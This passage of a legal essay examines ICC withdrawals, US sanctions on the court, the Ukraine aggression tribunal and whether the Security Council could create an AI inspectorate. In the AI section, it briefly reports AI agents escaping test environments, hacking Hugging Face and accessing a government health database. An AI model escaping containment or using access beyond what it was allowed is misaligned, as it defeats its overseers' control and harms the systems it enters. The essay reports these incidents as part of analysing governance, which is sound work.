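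Hungary's status is less clear. Viktor Orbán's government announced its withdrawal in April 2025, during a visit by the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was under an ICC arrest warrant. The withdrawal should have taken effect on 2 June 2026, but Libnanews (2026) reported that the official record still listed 125 members in late November, the same number as before Hungary gave notice. Unless another state had joined in the meantime, Hungary was still a member, and so were the six states that gave notice after it. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving immediately, which Article 127 does not allow.

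If all seven recent withdrawals take effect, the court will have 118 members. None of the seven is a large contributor, so the financial loss would be small. Losing automatic jurisdiction over new crimes in those countries would be more serious. Tajikistan's motive is fairly clear. It gave notice after Vladimir Putin visited and it failed, for the second time, to arrest him as its membership required.

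### Duterte and the duties that survive

The best test of Article 127 is the case of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. In February 2018 the ICC's prosecutor began a preliminary examination of killings in Duterte's campaign against illegal drugs, to decide whether to investigate. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal the following month. The judges authorised a full investigation only in September 2021, two and a half years after the withdrawal took effect.

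Duterte's lawyers argued that this was too late. In October 2025 the pre-trial judges disagreed, holding that the preliminary examination had already put the matter under the court's consideration. The court can therefore try him for killings before 17 March 2019 but not for later ones. Under his lawyers' reading, a government could have escaped the court by withdrawing as soon as a prosecutor showed interest, since a preliminary examination often lasts more than a year. A leader who expects to commit crimes can still protect himself by withdrawing his country early enough.

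The judges could apply the rule as written in Burundi's case because they authorised an investigation on 25 October 2017, two days before the country's withdrawal took effect.

Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague. By then, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr had fallen out with the Duterte family. The arrest fits the pattern in Serbia, where suspects became much easier to arrest once their opponents held power. Duterte's trial for crimes against humanity opened on 30 November 2026, and AP's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* calls it the court's biggest so far.

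### Sanctions from a non-party

The United States first imposed sanctions on ICC officials in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, over the court's investigation in Afghanistan. Joe Biden's government lifted them in April 2021. Trump signed a new order in February 2025, and his government sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, followed by judges and other officials. By November 2026 the list included 13 current and former staff members. The United States had also sanctioned a UN human rights expert and three Palestinian rights groups.

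Sanctions of this kind freeze a person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to supply him with money, goods or services. Foreigners who help him risk sanctions themselves. The sanctions can also disrupt daily life in Europe, where many services depend on American companies. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told the newspaper *Le Monde* that American firms had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

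On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself but delayed most of the effect for 180 days. Until 7 April 2027, a general licence allows some transactions needed to maintain or wind up dealings with the court, which Libnanews says include member states' contributions, salaries, rent and insurance. Separate licences cover telecommunications and business software, pensions and some transactions for detainees. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the aim was to shield Americans from prosecution. The US government described the delay as a chance for member states to negotiate a solution, while Human Rights Watch called it an ultimatum.

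Before April, the court replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, dropped a French insurer and paid employees part of their 2026 salaries early, according to Infokava (2026), which relays reporting by Justice Info and AP. Banking is the most urgent problem, because the sanctions cut the court off from American banks and from dollars. A project to give some victims medical care has already been delayed by more than a year because a partner organisation withdrew, the director of the court's Trust Fund for Victims told AP.

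The United States has also lobbied members to leave, and diplomats say Russia has too. Chad named the United States when it announced its withdrawal. American pressure does not explain all seven withdrawals. The three Sahel states had their own quarrel with Western governments, and Tajikistan's closest ties are with Russia.

The annual meeting of members was due to take place in New York, but on 28 September the Assembly's governing bureau moved it to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions might keep court officials, some delegates and campaigners away. Eleven days later, the United States sanctioned the court as a whole. The meeting opened on 30 November, the same day Duterte's trial began.

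The court's opponents also gained support when the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a declaration after a summit, raising concerns about the consent of states and the immunity of their officials. They called on the ICC and similar bodies not to "abuse their jurisdiction", according to Human Rights Watch. China had already raised the issue of consent in its 1993 speech, but Russia had voted for the Rome Statute in 1998. All three governments are now outside the court, and Putin is one of its suspects.

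The declaration does not change the Rome Statute. The three countries also cannot use the Security Council to pause the court's cases under Article 16 as long as France or the United Kingdom, both ICC members, is willing to veto a deferral. The declaration may matter more as a signal to smaller states, which now know that leaving the court would please three powerful governments.

### What members can offer, and how slowly

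At the start of the meeting in The Hague, members disagreed about whether to negotiate. Diplomats had circulated talking points beforehand that included removing the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Another idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions, an exemption the United States had obtained through the Council in 2002 and lost in 2004. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said his government was in contact with many other countries about possible proposals. Human Rights Watch opposed any deal that put powerful people beyond the court's reach, and warned that such a deal would in effect let the Trump administration decide whom the court could prosecute.

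Even members who wanted such a deal could not deliver it by April 2027. Amending the Rome Statute takes several steps under Article 121:

1. A member submits a text to the UN Secretary-General, who circulates it.
2. At least three months later, the Assembly decides whether to consider it.
3. If members cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of all of them must vote for it, which means 84 of the present 125.
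4. Seven-eighths of the members, or 110 states, must then ratify it. It takes effect a year later and binds every member.

Changes to the definitions of the crimes follow a separate rule and bind only the members that accept them, and purely institutional changes are easier. But restricting jurisdiction over non-party nationals would mean changing Article 12, and restoring immunity for heads of state would mean changing Article 27, so both would need all four steps. Justice Info estimated that a vote could take place in December 2027 at the earliest. Ratification could take far longer. In 2015 members agreed to delete Article 124, the seven-year opt-out for war crimes, but ten years later only a small fraction of the 110 or so members needed had ratified the change.

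These rules protect the court from hasty deals, but they also make it hard for members to get relief. Members could instead agree on an interpretation of the existing text. Under the Vienna Convention, judges must take such an agreement into account, but they need not follow it if it contradicts the treaty's wording. It is hard to see how an interpretation could give sitting presidents immunity, because under Article 27 official capacity does not exempt anyone from criminal responsibility.

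Pieter Omtzigt, a former Dutch member of parliament now at the think tank European Stability Initiative, wants members to refuse to negotiate. He has proposed that European central banks open accounts for the court, and diplomats have discussed asking the European Central Bank to handle its funds, with a solution by mid-February. This looks like the most useful of the defensive ideas, because a central bank does not depend on American customers the way a commercial bank does. But staff and suppliers would still need ordinary banks to receive their pay.

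Omtzigt and Human Rights Watch also want the EU to apply its Blocking Statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The EU extended the law to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. A software or insurance company might likewise choose the American market over the court, which has an annual budget of around €200 million.

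The sanctions can also be challenged in the American courts. Human Rights Watch and three other organisations sued on 11 August 2026, in one of seven cases against the sanctions. A victory could help Americans who work with the ICC, but it might come too late for April, and the administration could issue another order.

### A body its founders can close and a court outsiders can obstruct

The ICC has been working for a little over 24 years, about as long as the Yugoslavia tribunal existed. No resolution can close it. Under the Vienna Convention, states can end a treaty if all the parties agree, and a treaty doesn't end merely because membership falls below the number it needed to take effect. The ICC could therefore in theory lose more than half its members, fall below the 60 it needed to start, and still exist. In practice it would fail much earlier if Japan and the large European contributors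 stopped paying, or if no bank would handle their contributions.

ICC members also control the court's senior posts, and none of them has a veto. On 24 July 2026 they removed Khan as prosecutor for serious misconduct, and they expect to elect a successor in December 2027. Four days after his removal, the nine Council members were defending a mechanism whose prosecutor's term had expired and could not be renewed over Russia's objection. A single hostile permanent member can do more damage in the Council than a single hostile member can in the ICC's Assembly.

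The treaty gives the court much less protection from states that have not joined it. The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, so the statute does not oblige it to respect the court's bank accounts or let its judges travel. The Yugoslavia tribunal was a UN organ, so Article 105 of the Charter required every UN member, including the United States, to give it the privileges and immunities it needed to function. American sanctions against that tribunal would have broken the Charter. That protection has limits too, as the sanctions on the UN human rights expert show.

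However, a permanent member would rarely need to sanction a Council-created tribunal, because it has a veto. The United States signed the letter defending the residual mechanism about ten weeks before it sanctioned the ICC. The mechanism has no power to investigate American soldiers in Afghanistan or Israeli leaders over Gaza, and the Council could not give it that power without American consent.

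## The Ukraine aggression tribunal: a treaty where a veto blocks the Council

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine wanted a court to try Russian leaders for aggression, the crime of waging an unlawful war. The ICC had no jurisdiction, and Russia could veto any attempt by the Security Council to fill the gap. On 25 June 2025 Ukraine instead signed an agreement with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, to create the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. At the end of November 2026 the tribunal had a statute and a planned seat in The Hague, but no judges.

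### Why the ICC cannot try the invasion itself

The ICC can try war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide in Ukraine, and it has issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. For those crimes, prosecutors have to connect a leader to particular atrocities, whereas aggression concerns the decision to go to war. ICC members defined aggression at a 2010 conference in Kampala as planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression that is a manifest violation of the UN Charter "by its character, gravity and scale". Only someone who can control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it.

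The members also agreed on much narrower jurisdiction for aggression. Article 12 of the Rome Statute lets the court try a non-member's citizens for other crimes committed in a member state, but Article 15 *bis* rules this out for aggression unless the Security Council refers the situation. If Northland, a non-member, invaded Southland, a member, the ICC could try a Northland soldier for murdering prisoners there, but without a referral it could not try Northland's president for ordering the invasion. Ukraine joined the ICC on 1 January 2025, but this did not give the court jurisdiction over Russia's aggression because Russia is still not a member.

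Russia could veto either a referral or a new tribunal. On 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began, it vetoed a resolution deploring the attack. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, a procedural decision that Russia could not veto.

### Three ways around the veto

Hans Corell, the UN's chief lawyer from 1994 to 2004, negotiated the agreements behind the courts for Sierra Leone and Cambodia. In *A Special Tribunal for Ukraine on the Crime of Aggression* (2023), he proposed a free-standing court like Sierra Leone's, founded by an agreement between Ukraine and the UN. The Security Council had requested the Sierra Leone agreement, but the General Assembly had requested Cambodia's, and Corell wanted Ukraine to ask the Assembly for help. He relied on "Uniting for Peace", a 1950 resolution under which the Assembly can recommend collective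 measures, including armed force, when a veto prevents the Council from acting. If the Assembly can recommend force, he argued, it can surely ask the Secretary-General to negotiate an agreement.

This was a modest use of the Assembly's powers, since Ukraine would have consented to the court. Stahn (2023), in *From ‘Uniting for Peace’ to ‘Uniting for Justice?’*, also considered whether the Assembly could create a tribunal itself, with or without the consent of the state where the crimes took place. Some scholars doubt that it could, because the Assembly has no criminal jurisdiction to pass on to a subsidiary organ. Stahn replied by citing the *Tadić* decision, in which the judges held that a UN organ does not need judicial powers to create a court. Even if the Assembly had created a tribunal, it could not have ordered arrests.

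Stahn thought the obstacles were more often political than legal, and the Assembly's votes support that view. In March 2022, 141 states voted to deplore the invasion, but that November only 94 backed a resolution on compensation from Russia. A request for a tribunal might have received fewer votes still, and that would have weakened the tribunal's claim to represent the world.

Another option was a treaty among willing states, without the UN. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union had set the precedent in August 1945, when they founded the Nuremberg tribunal by agreement. But they occupied Germany and already held most of the accused. Ukraine's allies had no such control over Russia, which could easily dismiss their court as the work of its enemies.

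The United States and the United Kingdom preferred a court within Ukraine's own system, with foreign judges and international support. Its jurisdiction would have been simple, because Article 437 of Ukraine's criminal code already covers aggression. However, Ukraine's constitution forbids special courts, and a national court cannot try another country's serving president.

About 40 states negotiated over these choices in the Core Group, which met 14 times between January 2023 and March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). They settled on a free-standing court that would use Ukraine's jurisdiction, with a regional organisation taking the role Corell had intended for the UN. The General Assembly contributed a resolution in April 2025 that acknowledged the Council of Europe's help with the preparations.

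### Ukraine lends its jurisdiction

The agreement and statute published by the Council of Europe base the tribunal's power to try people on "the territorial jurisdiction of Ukraine". Ukraine lends this jurisdiction to the tribunal, much as ICC members do under Article 12. The Council of Europe, which has no criminal jurisdiction of its own, provides an existing administration, with staff rules, auditors, legal protection for employees and a formula for sharing costs. It had expelled Russia in March 2022, so Russia had no vote on the agreement.

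This foundation is easier to defend than a Council resolution because nobody has to show that a court is a measure to restore peace. An accused may still argue that Ukraine cannot delegate its jurisdiction in this way. The statute lets him challenge jurisdiction and appeal the ruling, and it does not define such a challenge as narrowly as the Lebanon tribunal's rules did. But the judges have yet to write their rules, which could include similar restrictions.

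Ukraine also decides which cases reach the tribunal, which gives one side in the war a lot of influence. Its prosecutor general refers evidence and asks the tribunal's prosecutor to consider charging specific people. The tribunal's prosecutor is independent and can decline, but the statute does not provide for an investigation without a referral.

The statute sets no start date for the crimes, as the Council of Europe's *About the Special Tribunal* confirms. The agreement's preamble recalls an opinion that the war of aggression began on 20 February 2014, so the judges may have to decide whether they can try anyone for the seizure of Crimea.

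### Serving leaders and absent defendants

International law gives officials two kinds of immunity. Functional immunity protects people for what they did on behalf of a state, even after they leave office, and the tribunal's statute excludes it completely. Personal immunity protects a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister from foreign courts, whatever the charge, and the statute keeps a version of it. If the prosecutor indicts someone in one of these posts, a judge must suspend the case until that person leaves office or someone presents an appropriate waiver. Meanwhile, the prosecutor can keep collecting evidence but cannot use coercive measures against the suspect.

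The tribunal can try people in their absence if the interests of justice require it. The accused must also have clearly given up the right to attend, or the tribunal must have taken all reasonable steps to inform him and bring him to court. Anyone convicted this way has a right to a retrial in person, unless he waives it in writing or accepts the judgment.

However, the tribunal can try someone in their absence only after a judge confirms the indictment, and no judge can confirm one against a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister. The tribunal could therefore try Russia's generals or defence minister without having them in custody, but not Putin while he remains president.

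This follows from the legal theory, because Ukraine cannot give the tribunal a power that its own courts lack. UN backing might have supported a rule denying immunity. In 2004 the Sierra Leone court's judges held that Charles Taylor had no immunity before them, although he was president of Liberia when he was indicted, and they relied partly on the UN's role in founding the court. The founders of the Ukraine tribunal chose the legally safer course, so Vladimir Putin, who ordered the invasion, can avoid trial by staying in office.

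### Members, money and the position in November 2026

Governments pay for the tribunal through an Enlarged Partial Agreement, a Council of Europe arrangement that only some members join and that is also open to non-members. Its participants form a Management Committee, which approves the budget and elects the judges and prosecutor. On 15 May 2026, 34 Council of Europe members, Australia, Costa Rica and the EU adopted the agreement and declared that they intended to join. Hungary, Serbia and Turkey were among the twelve Council of Europe members that did not.

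The arrangement has not yet taken effect. Under the decision in the Council of Europe's *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026), more than 16 participants must first complete their national procedures and find the budget acceptable, and the major contributors must agree. Ukraine's parliament approved membership on 25 November 2026 with 293 votes, according to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua. Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law three days later, BlackSeaNews reported. Ukraine was the tenth state to finish, after Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

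At least seven more participants are therefore needed. France, Germany and Italy, among the largest contributors to the Council of Europe, had not finished joining. European Pravda's *EU to become co-founder of special tribunal for Putin* (2026) explained in May that the EU's membership still needed the European Parliament's consent.

The founders plan to build the tribunal in stages:

| Stage | What happens | Estimated cost |
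|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | An advance team prepares the premises and organisation | About €30 million in total |
| Phase 1 | The tribunal recruits core staff, and its judges adopt rules, but it cannot try cases | €74–77 million a year for three years |
| Phase 2 | The tribunal investigates and tries cases | No estimate by March 2026 |

The European Commission reported these estimates from the Council of Europe. The EU has given €10 million for the advance team. A year of Phase 1, when the tribunal could not yet indict anyone, would cost more than a third of the ICC's 2026 budget request. The likely cost of full trials may explain why the larger contributors have been slow to commit.

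The founders seem to have learned from the Lebanon tribunal's collapse. Members must pay annual contributions, and Phase 1 can begin only when the tribunal has cash for its establishment and first year, and pledges for the next two. But the agreement requires Ukraine and the Council of Europe to end it if they cannot find money for the following twelve months. Under a Council of Europe draft of June 2025, a member that gave notice in May could leave at the end of that financial year, sooner than an ICC member can.

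The tribunal's expected starting date has slipped. When Ukraine signed the agreement, International Law Blog's *The Crime of Aggression* (2025) projected that the tribunal would be operational in 2026. By May 2026 Ukraine hoped for full operation in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *More than three dozen countries approve Enlarged Partial Agreement*. The Commission thought the partial agreement would probably not take effect before 2028, which looks more realistic. If Phase 1 started then and lasted the three years in the estimate, the tribunal could not indict anyone until about 2031. Voluntary contributions might allow some work to begin earlier.

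The Netherlands has to accept the tribunal on its territory as well. The Council of Europe's *Draft Resolution CM/Res(2026)… establishing the Enlarged Partial Agreement on the Management Committee* (2026) makes the start of the host-state agreement conditional on ten co-operation agreements and on commitments from other states to take in witnesses, prisoners and people the tribunal releases. The statute bars the tribunal from releasing detainees in the host country, and convicts cannot serve their sentences there.

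### What a treaty could not supply

The treaty let Ukraine and its partners found a court that Russia would have vetoed in the Security Council, and Russia cannot use the Council to close it. Any major contributor can still keep the tribunal from holding trials, because all of them must agree before the partial agreement takes effect and again before the tribunal moves to Phase 2. But unlike Russia, these governments chose to take part, and their leaders are not the ones the tribunal would try.

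Russia has no duty under the agreement to surrender suspects or evidence. Ukraine must carry out the tribunal's requests for arrests and documents without undue delay, but the other members need only "seek to co-operate", within the limits of their national law. If a Russian general visited one of these other members, it would have to arrest him only if a separate agreement or its own law required it. Their duty is weaker than that of ICC members, and far weaker than the one the Council imposed on every state in Resolution 827. The tribunal can partly compensate by sending requests under Ukraine's existing legal-assistance treaties.

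Getting custody of the accused would probably require a change of government in Russia, as it did in Serbia for the most senior suspects. Even that might not be enough, since Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens. In the meantime, the tribunal can hear evidence and reach verdicts by trying the accused in their absence. But anyone convicted this way could demand a retrial, perhaps decades later, and the governments paying for the tribunal might tire of trials without defendants present, as the Lebanon tribunal's donors did.

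The founders' hardest problem is the charge of selectivity. The tribunal can try only aggression against Ukraine. The United Kingdom, one of the first ten states to complete its procedures, joined the United States in invading Iraq in 2003, and no court has tried anyone for starting that war. This helps Russia present the tribunal as a weapon of its opponents, though it does not make the invasion of Ukraine any more lawful. Nor did the founders invent a special crime for Russians, since the statute's definition of aggression closely follows the ICC's. The limited membership makes the charge harder to answer. All 141 states that voted for a General Assembly resolution on Ukraine in February 2023 were entitled to join, but Australia and Costa Rica were the only states from outside the Council of Europe on the list in May 2026.

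A better answer would be to let the ICC try aggression on the same terms as its other crimes. ICC members met in July 2025 to discuss extending the court's jurisdiction over aggression, but put off further negotiations until 2029. Governments could also ratify the existing rules on aggression, the Kampala amendments. Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) had already proposed this to its government, and in *Aggresjonsforbrytelsen i norsk rett* (2026) it advised the government to consider joining the tribunal as well.

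## Could the Security Council create an AI oversight body?

Ukraine and its partners used a treaty because Russia would have vetoed a Security Council resolution. A resolution on AI would face the same obstacle, but the first question is whether the Council could legally create an AI oversight body even if no permanent member objected.

If the Council created a standing inspectorate, its inspectors could enter data centres, which house the computers that companies use to develop and run AI. They could check large training runs, the long computing jobs that produce a new AI model, and order a company to stop any run that exceeded a limit set by the Council. Every UN member would have to let the inspectors in.

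In paragraph 27 of *Tadić*, the ICTY's appeals judges asked three questions about the Council's powers: whether there was really a threat to the peace; if so, whether the Council could take any measure it liked or only those the Charter provides for in Articles 41 and 42; and, if only those, how a criminal court could be one of them. On the second question, they held that the measure must fit one of those articles, and this would apply equally to an AI inspectorate. The first and third questions are harder to answer for AI than they were for Yugoslavia.

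### A threat to the peace without a war

The Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal during a war, but it need not wait for violence before acting on AI, because Article 1 of the Charter includes the "prevention" of threats to the peace among the UN's purposes. The *Tadić* judges also treated the Council's settled practice, accepted by UN members, as evidence of what Article 39 covers. Three resolutions show that this practice now extends well beyond particular wars.

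In Resolution 2177 of 18 September 2014, the Council determined that "the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security, even though there had been no attack. The Council feared that the disease could cause unrest in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and undo years of work to stabilise the region. But it did not invoke Chapter VII, and it only urged or called on states to act. The Secretary-General set up the UN's emergency Ebola mission, with the General Assembly's support.

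The Council has not consistently built on that finding. In Resolution 2532 of July 2020, it described Covid-19 only as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on settling disputes peacefully. In December 2021, twelve members supported a draft resolution on the security effects of climate change, but Russia vetoed it.

Resolution 1373 of 28 September 2001 was much stronger. Acting under Chapter VII after the attacks of 11 September, the Council declared any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace. It ordered every state, with no end date, to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, and it set up a committee to monitor compliance. The Council was still using this counter-terrorism system 25 years later, when it met to discuss militants' use of AI and drones, according to Global Issues' *Security Council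 LIVE* (2026).

Resolution 1540 of 28 April 2004 is the closest precedent for AI because the Council used it to regulate a dangerous technology in every country without waiting for a particular attack. The Council found that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to the peace. It ordered every state to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring these weapons, and to control the materials needed for them.

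None of the three resolutions is a complete precedent for an AI inspectorate. The Ebola resolution shows that a threat needn't involve hostile intent, but it created no obligations. The other two created general and permanent obligations, but were aimed mainly at people who intend to kill.

France tried to connect AI to the weapons precedent in September 2026. It told the Council that AI makes it easier to acquire expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The argument is convincing for biological weapons, because the Council has already called their proliferation a threat and could present AI controls as a way to carry out Resolution 1540.

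The Council would go further if it found that people might lose control of AI, although it would have some evidence to cite. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel on AI described how OpenAI's agents (programs that act with little supervision) escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. These incidents show that systems in one country can cause harm in another, but the catastrophe that would most clearly justify an inspectorate is still a prediction.

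The Council has established authority to treat a general danger as a threat to the peace. It is fairly safe to infer that this authority extends to AI, since international judges have left the decision almost entirely to the Council.

### The objection that the Council was legislating

Critics of Resolutions 1373 and 1540 said the Council was making laws for the world instead of responding to a crisis. In the debate on Resolution 1540, India warned that legislating under Chapter VII could upset the Charter's balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a Council member, doubted that fifteen states should write such rules for everyone else.

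Other governments disagreed about whether the resolution needed Chapter VII. Security Council Report quotes Brazil's argument that Chapter VII was unnecessary because Article 25 already makes Council decisions binding, and Algeria took a similar view. The United Kingdom thought Chapter VII would underline how serious the Council was. The United States agreed that the duties should be binding but said the draft was "not about enforcement". All fifteen members, including Pakistan, Brazil and Algeria, then voted in favour.

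The critics had a good textual argument, and the *Tadić* judges wrote that the UN has no legislature. But the critics' objection is weaker now than it was in 2004, because states have been reporting on their compliance with both resolutions for more than twenty years, and the judges relied on this kind of practice to interpret the Charter.

The objection would still be stronger against an AI inspectorate. Under Resolution 1540, each government writes and enforces its own laws, and the Council's committee relies largely on what governments tell it. The Council took much of Resolution 1373, adopted in 2001, from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet come into force. For AI, the Council would have no treaty to copy, so it would have to decide for itself which training runs were too dangerous and then send inspectors to enforce its decision.

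### Whether a permanent inspectorate is a measure for peace

The *Tadić* judges read Article 41 as covering any measure short of armed force, including one that the UN carries out itself. Later judges have accepted that reading, so a government could treat it as established.

The Council has also created an inspectorate before. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, after the Gulf War, it set up a Special Commission to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile sites. In Resolution 715 that October, it approved plans to monitor Iraq indefinitely, including civilian plants capable of making weapons. The inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons, but Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and inspections did not resume for almost four years.

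The weapons inspections in Iraq are a better precedent than the Yugoslavia tribunal for the powers an AI inspectorate would need. But Iraq had just lost a war and had accepted Resolution 687 as a condition of the ceasefire, so the inspections do not establish that the Council can inspect every country permanently.

Article 39 sets the harder requirement, that a measure must serve "to maintain or restore" peace. An inspectorate could meet it by preventing a disaster, since "maintain" covers prevention. Permanence is a more serious problem. Judge Sidhwa accepted the Yugoslavia tribunal because its purpose, duration and territory were all limited, and an AI inspectorate would be limited only in purpose. His opinion was not binding, and Resolution 1373 also has no limit on duration or territory. But no court has approved a permanent, worldwide body with powers of entry, so the claim that Article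 41 allows one is an inference.

A fixed term would address part of Sidhwa's concern but allow any permanent member to end the body by vetoing its renewal. Alternatively, the Council could begin with specific facilities or a particular danger, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon. That would be easier to defend legally, though the inspectors might miss other risks.

The comparison with a tribunal also fails because the two bodies would enforce different kinds of rules. Boutros-Ghali could say that the Yugoslavia tribunal would apply only existing customary law, because murdering prisoners was already a crime everywhere. Training a large AI model is not a crime under customary law, so the inspectorate would be restricting companies whose work might otherwise be lawful.

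An inspectorate would also need governments to cooperate much faster than they did with the tribunal. The tribunal could still try Karadžić after almost 13 years on the run, but an order to stop a training run is useless once the company has finished the model and copied it elsewhere.

### Limits from the Charter's purposes

The *Tadić* judges wrote that the Council must respect the UN's purposes and principles, stay within the powers of the UN as a whole, and follow the Charter's division of power among the UN's organs. How these limits would apply to AI is mostly inference.

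Because the Council's job is peace and security, it could have an inspectorate look for models that might help terrorists make weapons, but it would find it hard to justify giving that inspectorate authority over job losses or copyright. When British foreign secretary Ed Miliband mentioned jobs and child protection to the Council in September 2026, he was describing plans for the United Kingdom's G20 presidency, according to the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

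Article 26 is a less obvious obstacle. It makes the Council responsible for preparing plans to regulate armaments but requires it to submit them "to the Members of the United Nations". This suggests the drafters expected any general system of arms control to need states' agreement. If the Council can't impose permanent controls on all weapons, it would be odd if it could impose them on a mostly civilian technology. A supporter of a Council-created body could reply that Article 26 covers peacetime planning and does not restrict Chapter VII once the Council has found a threat. Resolution 1540 supports that reply, although it dealt mainly with non-state actors and expressly left existing arms treaties unchanged.

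The Charter also bases the UN on the sovereign equality of its members. The permanent members can veto a measure, but nothing in the Charter exempts them from one the Council has adopted. If a resolution opened every other country's data centres to inspection but not theirs, other states could complain that its real purpose was to protect the permanent members' technological lead. The Council often treats states differently, as it did with Iraq, so unequal treatment alone would not make the body unlawful. But the unequal treatment would need a reason connected with the threat, and it is hard to find one for exempting the countries with the most advanced AI.

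### Who could review the inspectors

*Tadić* does little to help a company that wants to challenge such a body. The judges could examine the Council's decision because they sat on a court and had to determine whether they had jurisdiction to try the defendant. An inspectorate would have no such incidental jurisdiction unless the Council attached a tribunal to it.

The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for an advisory opinion, or a state might raise the issue in a dispute with another state. A company cannot bring a case to the ICJ. The ICJ would probably start by assuming that the Council had acted lawfully. In its 1962 opinion on UN expenses, it held that action appropriate to one of the UN's stated purposes is presumed to be within the organisation's powers.

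It might do better in a European court, as Yassin Kadi did. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Every state then had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so through a regulation. Kadi had no hearing and did not see the evidence. In 2005 the EU's lower court dismissed his entire challenge. It reasoned that reviewing the regulation would mean indirectly reviewing the Council's decision. The court could do that only against the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, and it found no breach of them.

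The European Court of Justice reversed this on 3 September 2008. It said it was reviewing an EU law, not the Council's resolution, and that an international agreement could not override the fundamental rights on which the EU's legal order was based. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial protection and to property. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months to let the EU correct these faults.

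The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons and listed him again. The lower court annulled that decision in 2010, and the European Court of Justice upheld the result on 18 July 2013. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis. The EU authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations Kadi denied. By then the UN committee had removed him from its list, after a review by an ombudsperson whose post the Council had created in 2009. The court found that the UN's improved procedure still did not give people effective judicial protection.

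If the AI inspectorate ordered a French company to stop a training run, France would normally need French or EU law to enforce the order, and the company could challenge that law or the decision applying it. If a court followed *Kadi*, the company could demand reasons and make the authorities produce evidence. It probably couldn't insist on a warning before an inspection, because the European Court of Justice accepted in 2008 that advance notice of an asset freeze would defeat the purpose of the freeze. A judge might annul the European measure, but France would still have to meet its obligations under the UN Charter, which prevail over those under its other treaties. France would then have to break either EU law or the Charter until someone changed the order.

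The *Kadi* judgments are established EU law on asset freezes. It is reasonable to infer that they would also apply to inspections, since EU courts already review the Commission's surprise inspections in competition cases. An inspectorate that gave written reasons, kept evidence that judges could see and offered a quick independent appeal would be less likely to lose in court. Some of that evidence might be trade secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon, so judges would need secure ways to handle it.

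In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a US appeals court held that private people could not enforce a Council resolution on Namibia, because the resolution was not by itself law in American courts. Inspectors from a Council-created AI body would probably need an act of Congress to enter an American data centre without its owner's consent, and the act would have to satisfy the constitutional limits on searches.

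### What the Council has done about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to the UN. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that at that meeting China said AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired another meeting in December 2024.

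South Korea presided over an open debate on 24 September 2025, recorded in the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The American government had changed by then, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said his country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. China said at the same meeting that governments urgently needed a consensus on global AI governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). On 31 December, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a non-binding joint statement on AI's benefits and risks for peace, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council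 in the AI Era* welcomed.

The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said misuse and loss of control were grave enough to be important questions for the Council, as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported. He wanted narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common tests and a way to notify other countries of incidents. He also proposed verification systems to let states check each other's commitments, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*.

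Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei's verification proposal comes closest to an inspectorate, but it assumes that states have already made the commitments that would be verified. Press accounts of the two speeches mention no request for a body created under Chapter VII.

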